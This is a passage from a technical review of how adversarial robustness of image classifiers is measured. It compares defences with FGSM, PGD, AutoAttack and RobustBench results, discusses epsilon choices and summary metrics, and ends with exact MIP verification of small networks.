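Dong and colleagues drew such curves for eight networks on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, some defended and some ordinary, using 15 attacks. They loaded the weights that each defence's inventors published and gave every network the same attack settings. They tested all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 ImageNet images, so the ImageNet sampling error is about 3 points either way for accuracies near 50%.

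For attacks that work within a fixed epsilon, they searched for the smallest epsilon at which the attack succeeded on each image. An image counts as fooled from that epsilon upwards, so the accuracy curves can't rise again when FGSM overshoots. They also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries. These curves show how many steps or queries an attack needs, which can differ greatly between two networks that both end at 0% accuracy.

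The clearest reversal is between two large networks trained for an epsilon of 8/255, one with PGD training and the other with TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and the altered image. Under white-box attacks, the TRADES network was more accurate at an epsilon of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. The accuracy curves must also cross below 8/255, because the PGD-trained network has higher clean accuracy (87.3% against 84.9%) but is less accurate at 8/255.

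That first crossing comes from clean accuracy. When plotted as fooling rates, both curves start at zero, and at 8/255 the rates under the basic iterative method (BIM) are 45% for PGD training and 33% for TRADES. A defence that lowers clean accuracy to gain robustness will usually produce such a crossing.

The order also depends on the attack. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | NES | NAttack |
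|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Provable bound | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| Random noise | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Diverse ensemble | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

The ensemble, three networks trained to spread their predictions differently, ties with PGD training under FGSM but is 36 points behind it under BIM. NES and NAttack use only the network's output probabilities. Under NES, the network with random noise inside it ranks first, apparently because the noise disrupts the gradient that NES estimates from its queries. Ranking the defences by their lowest accuracy in the table puts TRADES first, at 55.8%, and the ensemble last, at 2.4%. This is the fairest ranking possible from the table, although each figure is only an upper bound on the defence's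 accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network did best under white-box attacks, while two defences that randomise the input had the highest accuracy in most tests with query attacks. An evaluator who ran only query attacks would think the randomised defences were best.

### An L-infinity defence under other limits

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used three norms to attack a published MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against L-infinity attacks. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network, one that first rounds every pixel to black or white, and their own classifier, Binary ABS. Binary ABS also rounds the pixels, then chooses the digit whose generative model best reproduces the image.

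Each cell gives the median smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found, followed by the accuracy at a fixed limit.

| Network | L-infinity, limit 0.3 | L2, limit 1.5 | L0, limit 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| With rounding | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

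Mądry and colleagues' network has the highest accuracy in the L-infinity column and the lowest in the L0 column, where changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. In L2, the median perturbation needed to fool it is 27% larger than for the ordinary network, and its accuracy at a perturbation size of 1.5 is 35% instead of 8%. Schott and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that the defence is no better than an undefended network in L2.

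Even that L2 weakness is easy to miss. The L2 version of BIM left the network 88% accurate, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, left it 37% accurate. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5. An evaluator using only gradient attacks would have concluded that training in one norm had protected the network in another, when the attacks had again failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

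The L-infinity result also depends heavily on the limit of 0.3. The median is the epsilon at which accuracy falls to 50%, so the network's accuracy drops from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at 0.34. Binary ABS's accuracy is 77% at 0.3 and doesn't fall to 50% until 0.44. The two curves therefore cross between 0.3 and 0.34, just beyond the training epsilon. Part of Binary ABS's lead may come from weaker attacks, because its design prevents the usual gradient computation, as Schott and colleagues acknowledge.

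None of this strictly breaks the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that attackers should test a defence under its stated threat model, and Mądry and colleagues claimed robustness on MNIST only up to 0.3 in L-infinity. But Carlini and colleagues also consider attacks outside the threat model useful research, because such attacks show where a defence may not help much in practice.

### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

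A linear classifier shows the effect exactly. If an image's score exceeds the decision threshold by a margin $m$ and the classifier has weights $w$, the smallest perturbations that reach the threshold are

$$d_\infty = \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

Suppose two classifiers each have a margin of 1. One uses a single pixel with a weight of 2, and the other uses 100 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each.

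| Classifier | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | Pixels to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 light pixels | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |

An L-infinity attacker can change all 100 lightly weighted pixels by the full epsilon, so the classifier that relies on one pixel is five times as robust in that norm. In L2, the more pixels the attacker changes, the less it can change each one, and the classifier that relies on 100 pixels is twice as robust.

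Risse and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve along the epsilon axis. The factor between L-infinity and L2 is $\sum_i|w_i| / \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is 1 for the first classifier and 10 for the second. Because the factor differs between classifiers, two curves may cross in one norm but not in the other. In a deep network, the shape of the curve can also change.

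Rounding has a similar effect. On a pure black-and-white image, it removes any change with an L-infinity norm below 0.5. But once a black pixel passes 0.5, rounding turns it fully white, so flipping $k$ pixels takes an L2 change of $0.5\sqrt{k}$, half the change needed without rounding. This fits the table, where rounding raises the L-infinity median from 0.08 to 0.34 and lowers the L2 median from 1.1 to 0.9. The L-infinity median is below 0.5 probably because real digits have grey pixels along their edges, which are closer to the rounding threshold.

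The first layer of the MNIST challenge network also filters out small pixel changes. Such a network is trained on images whose pixels are changed by at most 0.3, so it isn't trained to resist large changes to a few pixels. An L2 limit of 1.5 is large enough for an attack to turn two black pixels white.

On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues found that the robustness of adversarially trained networks did extend from L-infinity to L2. Their L2 tests included the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so weak gradients are unlikely to fully explain the result. Colour photographs have few pure black or white pixels, which may leave less room for a defence based on thresholds. Risse and colleagues found similar evidence in small CIFAR-10 networks, where one method gave better curves in both norms when it trained against L-infinity perturbations than when it trained against L2 perturbations of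 up to 0.1. Whether robustness carries over between norms therefore has to be tested for each data set and defence.

### Replacing the curve with one number

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and the median of these distances is a common summary. Schott and colleagues count an image the network already misclassifies as distance 0 and a failed attack as infinite distance. A few extreme distances hardly affect the median, but a single failed attack would make the mean infinite.

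The median doesn't depend on a choice of epsilon, but it compares models at 50% accuracy, which is just as arbitrary. Mądry and colleagues' network and the network with rounding have the same L-infinity median of 0.34, although their accuracies at 0.3 differ by 24 points. A network with a clean accuracy below 50% has a median of zero, however well it resists attack on the images it classifies correctly. An attack that fails on most images gives an infinite median, as the one-step L2 attack did on Mądry and colleagues' network.

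The area under the curve of accuracy against epsilon uses every point in a range. Divided by the length of the range, it is the average accuracy under attack. For the two invented networks with five images each, the summaries disagree:

| Summary | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Median smallest perturbation | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average accuracy, epsilon 0 to 0.2 | 80% | 66% |
| Average accuracy, epsilon 0 to 0.3 | 53% | 61% |

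Extending the range from 0.2 to 0.3 reverses the order. The area also depends on clean accuracy, a problem Cinà and colleagues point out. A network that labels 60% of clean images correctly and whose predictions never change under attack has an average accuracy of 60%. This is almost the same as network B's 61%, although B's fooling rate at 0.3 is 80% and the other network's is zero.

The measure $R$ from Kunhardt and colleagues removes this dependence by dividing by the accuracy at the start of the range. $R - 1$ is the average relative change in accuracy over the range, although they describe $R$ as the rate at which accuracy changes. A sudden fall and a gradual one with the same area therefore give the same $R$. $R$ also leaves out clean accuracy. A program that answers "3" for every image gets the maximum $R$ of 1, because no attack can change its answer.

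Kunhardt and colleagues used $R$ to compare MNIST with CIFAR-10 over L-infinity epsilons from 0 to 0.3. Fully trained LeNets had an average $R$ of 0.52 on MNIST and 0.097 on CIFAR-10. The standard deviations across the 20 random seeds were 0.011 and 0.008, so retraining changed the average fooling rate by about one percentage point. Differences between seeds at a single epsilon may have been larger, since averaging over a range can smooth them out. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.040.

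The paper concludes that MNIST networks are inherently more robust. The gap is far too large for the seeds to explain, but the range of epsilons suits MNIST better. The largest epsilon normally used on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, and roughly 90% of the range lies above that. An $R$ of 0.097 means that accuracy under attack averaged less than random guessing would give, so it is of little use for comparing the networks at small epsilons. Kunhardt and colleagues also caution that $R$ can mislead when data sets have different numbers of classes, because guessing between two classes is right half the time.

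### Choosing a range of epsilons

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity epsilon of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey image, so comparing models at that epsilon doesn't measure anything about the networks.

Robustness on every image can become impossible at an epsilon well below 0.5. If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart, their midpoint is $D/2$ from each. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which must be wrong for at least one of the two images. So no classifier can be robust on both at an epsilon of $D/2$ or more.

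Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in samples of 10,000 images. The last column halves it.

| Data set and norm | Smallest distance | Conflict begins at |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MNIST, L2 | 3.03 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs, L-infinity | 0.07 | 0.035 |

One estimate places the start of the unavoidable conflict on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of about 0.25, close to the full distance, but the midpoint argument places it at half that distance, 0.135. PGD training overtook TRADES at an epsilon of 0.15, which is above that midpoint and almost five times the epsilon both networks were trained for. The reversal therefore matters little to someone worried about changes of 8/255. On traffic signs, however, 8/255 is just below the point of conflict, so an epsilon that is modest for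 one data set can be near the limit for another.

These limits come from the closest pair in each sample, so the conflict may affect only a few images at epsilons slightly above them. They also don't guarantee that smaller epsilons are safe, because a perturbation can change what people see without reaching another image in the data set. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a search for such changes on MNIST. The search found altered digits, within the networks' own norm limits, that people labeled differently from robust networks, including some with certificates. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that MNIST networks trained to resist ordinary perturbations did worse than others on changes of this kind.

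If an attacker turns a 3 into an image that people read as an 8, the fooling rate counts a network that correctly answers "8" as fooled and one that still answers "3" as robust. Showing people digits with random noise would not reveal this problem, because such noise rarely turns one digit into another. The evaluator has to search for changes that make people read a different digit, and have people label the results.

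The storage format sets the lower end of the range, since the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Dong and colleagues found a median distance of 0.002 under BIM for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which is less than one brightness level. An attacker would have to enlarge such a perturbation for it to survive being saved as a normal image file. For limits between these ends, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to justify their choice by what a realistic attacker could do or by the variation they expect in use.

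### The case for a fixed epsilon

Most papers don't report a curve of results over a wide range of epsilon. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on robustness from three large machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one epsilon, five for a few, and five for a wide range. The usual L-infinity values are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and Risse and colleagues knew of no paper that gave reasons for choosing them.

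An arbitrary convention is still useful if everyone follows it. The MNIST challenge leaderboard could rank eighteen attacks only because all used an epsilon of 0.3. Without a convention, papers report different measures, which Cinà and colleagues complain prevents reliable comparison. A fixed epsilon also stops authors from picking the value at which their defence looks best. With the two invented networks, such a choice could turn a 40-point deficit into a 60-point lead. Fixing epsilon also saves computation, since a full curve requires either a minimum-norm attack or a separate search for each image.

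The drawback is that researchers start to train for the conventional epsilon. Risse and colleagues found that the curve of an MNIST network trained for an epsilon of 0.1 bends at about 0.1, possibly because training had moved the decision boundaries just past that distance. Also testing one epsilon below the conventional value and one above it takes only two more attack runs and would expose a sharp drop. For Mądry and colleagues' network, a result at 0.35 would have shown an accuracy below 50%, compared with 88% at 0.3.

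## Re-testing published defences with a standard set of attacks

Two results at the same epsilon are comparable only if the attacks used were about equally strong. Researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attack, its step size and its number of steps themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed testing every defence with the same four attacks at the same settings, which they called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers.

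### Four attacks with fixed settings

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, which Croce and Hein call Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel across its whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. This lets it explore the permitted set with long steps before refining the best image found with shorter ones.

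The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which can have a gradient of zero when a network's scores are very large, as on the distilled networks. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for the scores. With the scores sorted so that $z_{(1)}$ is the highest, its basic form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

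The numerator is the true label's lead over the best wrong label, and the loss is positive when the network is wrong. If the true label has a score of 9 and the next two labels have 7 and 2, the loss is −2/7. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so a defence cannot flatten it by enlarging its scores. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which replaces the best wrong label in the numerator with a chosen target $t$ and changes the denominator to $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})/2$. AutoAttack runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. These are all the wrong labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nine out of 999 on ImageNet.

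The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the decision boundary between the true label and a target as locally flat to look for the nearest point on the other side. AutoAttack again runs it for nine targets, and FAB succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within epsilon. FAB uses gradients of the scores, so a saturated softmax does not stop it.

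The Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image without using gradients, and keeps a change if it moves the output scores closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, so one minus its robust accuracy, computed over the images the network initially classified correctly, is a combined fooling rate. On most networks, the four attacks together fool few more images than the best single attack. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, targeted Auto-PGD alone reduced accuracy to 44.28%, and all four attacks reduced it to 44.04%. The main benefit of using four is that the best attack may differ between networks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did up to 89 percentage points worse than the best attack on the same network, the Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.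 Auto-PGD with DLR was never more than 12 points behind.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR.

### Reported accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack

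Of the networks Croce and Hein tested, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same image the same label. For all but one of these, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the original figure came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. A few of the differences include some sampling error because the original papers used only part of the test set.

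The fall in accuracy depended strongly on how the defence worked. For twelve CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD or a close variant (TRADES, faster versions, extra data or an added penalty), the falls ranged from 0.3 to 4.7 points. All 13 large falls were in other kinds of defence, including networks with a new training loss, an unusual activation function or a penalty on internal features, and ensembles whose members were trained to disagree. The largest was on MNIST, where a defence that its inventors had measured at 64.25% accuracy scored 0% under AutoAttack.

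Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on networks that make random choices when classifying, and averaged each gradient over 20 passes. Accuracy fell in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

These results don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because some research groups never replied or could not supply their networks. But the networks tested came from recent leading conferences, and many of the original evaluations had used PGD. Croce and Hein also found that even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines could overestimate robustness.

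### How well PGD predicts AutoAttack

Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD on the same weights, so its results can be compared directly with AutoAttack's. The PGD figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 100 steps of size ε/4, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.83% | 44.04% | 0.8 points |
| PGD training, stopped early | 56.82% | 53.42% | 3.4 points |
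| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 61.86% | 59.53% | 2.3 points |
| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 36.64% | 30.2 points |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.10% | 26.93% | 42.2 points |
| New loss, no adversarial training | 85.73% | 0.00% | 85.7 points |

PGD ranks the last three networks above the first three, and AutoAttack ranks them all below.

Among the twelve conventionally trained networks, accuracy under PGD predicts accuracy under AutoAttack well. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published results, is 0.98 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.00). Accuracy is on average 2.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. In 64 of the 66 possible pairs, the same network is more accurate under both attacks. In both of the other pairs, a network trained with a version of adversarial training that needs less compute is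 more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack.

For the other sixteen CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 or 0.031, the correlation is 0.39, and its interval includes zero. Their accuracy averages 51.3% under PGD and 29.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.3% and 49.7% for the conventional group. Networks with a PGD accuracy of about 50% can therefore have very different accuracies under AutoAttack, depending on how they were trained. But four of the sixteen, including two trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss, had accuracies only about 3 points apart under the two attacks.

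On CIFAR-10, PGD overestimated accuracy by more than 5 points on eleven of the 28 networks. Comparing results from a second loss would have exposed all eleven. Auto-PGD's two losses gave accuracies at least 7 points apart on each of these networks, and at most 3.9 points apart on the other seventeen. The pattern comes from only these 28 networks, so it needs testing on new ones.

It already fails on MNIST. These are results for six of the nine MNIST networks, at an epsilon of 0.3:

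| Training | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for certificates | 95.23% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 93.97% | 93.96% |
| TRADES | 94.10% | 93.60% | 93.58% | 92.97% | 92.81% |
| Level-set control | 98.83% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 90.86% | 90.85% |
| PGD training | 90.88% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Learned attack generator | 93.66% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 88.00% | 87.99% |
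| Fast adversarial training | 87.40% | 86.68% | 86.34% | 83.07% | 82.93% |

On the network trained against a learned attack generator, attacks using the two losses give accuracies within half a point of each other, but both overestimate the network's accuracy by more than 5 points. Only the Square Attack reveals this error. It was at least as strong as any gradient attack on all nine MNIST networks, and Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack outperforming gradient attacks as a sign of gradient masking. The level-set network also ranks first by a wide margin under PGD, but fifth of the nine under AutoAttack. For small digit classifiers at this epsilon, adding a gradient-free attack is therefore more useful than adding another loss.

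AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy too. The network in the PGD training row appears to be the one from the MNIST challenge, because its reported accuracy of 89.62% matches the leaderboard's. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.50% and the best contest entry reduced it to 88.00%, so AutoAttack missed at least 50 errors in 10,000 images.

Later work has produced more exceptions on CIFAR-10. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 54.25% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD but a lower figure under AutoAttack, and attributes the difference to training on images made with PGD. One of the fast training methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reached 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Subtracting the conventional group's average drop of 2.6 points from the PGD figure would have given an estimate of almost 49%.

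### When one attack is enough

A single-attack figure is best used to show that a network is vulnerable, since a high fooling rate needs no confirmation from a second attack. If the network is undefended, one good attack also fools it on nearly every image that a larger set of attacks would. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) includes an undefended six-layer convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 64.75% on CIFAR-100. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 4.75%. The last column of the AutoAttack results shows 3.48%, and the figures fall from column to column, which suggests that each column adds one attack to those before it. If so, the three extra attacks raised the fooling rate only from 92.7% to 94.6%.

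A stronger attack can make networks harder to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly every network that lacked adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. A weaker attack leaves measurable differences between networks, but those differences may partly reflect the choice of attack. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) ranked small networks of many designs under FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and the Square Attack. The rankings agreed more closely across different epsilons of one attack than across different attacks.

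Researchers can also use single-attack figures to track progress within one family of defences. Because the correlation is 0.98, a researcher adjusting the settings of PGD training can learn most of what matters from PGD alone. This also takes much less computation. AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries on an image that resists all its attacks, while a single PGD run of 100 steps may be enough to compare two versions of the same training method.

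Comparing two networks under PGD is reliable only when the difference between them is large enough. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the difference between two networks' gaps has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A lead of 5 points under PGD will almost certainly remain under AutoAttack, but a lead of 1 point may not. The correlation also gives no evidence about defences outside the family, where a reliable test is needed most.

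### Defences already tested with adaptive attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, whereas almost none did so in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of a baseline network without the defence. Every group that had proposed a defence acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

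"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" broke all thirteen defences it tested, but it chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail. The paper also doesn't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. The result does show that having run an adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only techniques already available to the earlier evaluators, who had often reused an attack built for another defence.

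No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". This limits what any fixed set of attacks, including AutoAttack, can establish. AutoAttack's four attacks cover several known reasons why attacks fail, such as a bad step size, a saturated loss and useless gradients, but a new defence may make all four fail for a reason nobody anticipated when choosing them. Once a set becomes standard, researchers may also adjust their defences until those defences do well against it, even without intending to exploit its weaknesses.

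A fixed set is still worth running first. AutoAttack, without any adjustment, reduced the accuracy of one defence with a new training loss to 0%, and an attack that Tramèr and colleagues built specifically for it left under 0.5%. Anyone can also rerun AutoAttack and get nearly the same figure. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench and its state in 2026

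The public leaderboard RobustBench tries to combine both kinds of test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules. A network must have generally non-zero gradients, make no random choices when classifying, and run no optimisation loop for each image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. A new entry needs a publicly available paper and the trained weights, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. They accept entries without weights for a time but mark them as unverified.

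AutoAttack prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The organisers then ask for adaptive evaluations. A network with an unusual activation function prompted this rule. The original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy for it, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running the Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.40%. Most of the MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's test would probably trigger the same warning.

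In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, none newer than 2024. It ranks them by best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. The top entry has 73.71%, and an undefended network at the bottom has 0.0%.

For 16 of the 98 networks, another evaluation has lowered AutoAttack's figure. Eleven of these changes are 0.13 points or less, but the others are larger:

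| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural differential equation | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Unusual activation function | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The neural differential equation would rank fifth instead of sixteenth by AutoAttack alone. The two columns are equal for the other 82 networks, but this doesn't mean that someone tried an adaptive attack and failed. The column that records whether AutoAttack may be unreliable reads "Unknown" for 31 networks.

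Readers can easily take a network's robustness from the wrong column of RobustBench's table. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the clean accuracy of RobustBench's networks with that of ordinary ones, names the larger MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%. That network's best known accuracy is 73.10%, which puts it second.

AutoAttack remains a standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it alongside FGSM, PGD and a CW attack, and describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses AutoAttack's version for randomised networks as its main test and reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is higher than any best known robust accuracy on RobustBench, but the leaderboard excludes randomised networks,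 and Habibi and colleagues say the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

Some researchers also shorten the standard test to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 2,500 test images, a quarter of the full set, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. With that many images and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 2 points either way, so small differences from the leaderboard could be due to sampling error.

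Small networks are almost absent from RobustBench. Bunzel counts 186 defended networks in its four tracks for adversarial perturbations, which cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not MNIST. Most of the CIFAR-10 entries are large residual networks, and only one is a plain five-layer convolutional network. It ranks 92nd, with 44.73% accuracy on clean images and 32.64% under AutoAttack. But it comes with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, so a stronger attack could fool it on at most 40 more of the 10,000 test images.

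## Small networks whose worst-case error can be bounded or computed

Proofs like the one for RobustBench's five-layer network are easiest to find for small networks. For a few of these, a solver can determine whether each test image has an adversarial example. This gives the exact worst-case error, and so how many adversarial examples an attack missed.

### Turning a network into linear constraints

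Most small convolutional networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The convolutional and fully connected layers are linear, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Which piece applies to an image depends on which ReLUs receive positive inputs.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this property to search for adversarial examples exactly. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input $x$ and output $y$, and $x$ can only lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. They add a variable $a$, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and require

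$$y \le x - l(1-a), \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the last two inequalities force $y$ to be 0, and the second then requires $x \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the first two force $y = x$, and the last requires $x \ge 0$. An L-infinity limit adds only a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. The solver looks for permitted pixel values that give a wrong label a higher score than the true one. It either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, which gives a certificate for the image.

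Take an invented network with one pixel, which the attacker may change by $\delta$, up to 0.1 in either direction. Two ReLUs have the inputs $10\delta$ and $10\delta - 0.5$ and the outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. The true label's lead over the only wrong label is

$$m = 0.6 - y_1 + 2y_2.$$

The quickest way to bound $m$ is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each ReLU separately and ignores how they are connected. Here $y_1$ is at most 1 and $y_2$ is at least 0, so $m$ is at least −0.4. This bound doesn't establish whether $m$ can be negative, because it combines values that don't occur together. $y_1$ reaches 1 only at $\delta = 0.1$, where $y_2$ is 0.5.

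A linear program keeps the connection but lets $a$ take fractional values. The constraints then allow $y_1$ to be as high as 0.75 at $\delta = 0.05$, where its true value is 0.5, and the bound on $m$ improves only to −0.15. The solver gets an exact answer by splitting the problem into two cases. If the first ReLU is off, $m$ is at least 0.6. If it is on, $y_1$ equals $10\delta$ and the minimum of $m$ is 0.1, at $\delta = 0.05$. Both values are positive, so no permitted change fools the network.

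If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the solver would find an adversarial example at $\delta = 0.05$. This version makes errors only for changes between 0.04 and 0.06, so an FGSM step to 0.1 would overshoot them.

With $n$ ReLUs that can be on or off, there are up to $2^n$ cases. The smaller of the two convolutional designs that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 4,804 ReLUs, but in one such network only about 121 could switch within an epsilon of 0.1 of a typical test image. The solver ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong labels before the main search, and it needed no splitting for more than 95% of the images. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the ranges $l$ and $u$ with one symmetric range for each ReLU, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

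### How many errors PGD missed

The solver had up to 20 minutes per image. The small convolutional network in the table has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 units. The large one has four convolutional layers and 48,064 ReLUs. Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. All columns after epsilon are shares of the whole test set.

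| Network and training | Epsilon | Clean error | Error under PGD | Errors the solver found | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
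| Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% |
| Small convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| Fully connected, 2 × 200 units, PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| Fully connected, 500 units, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
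| Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
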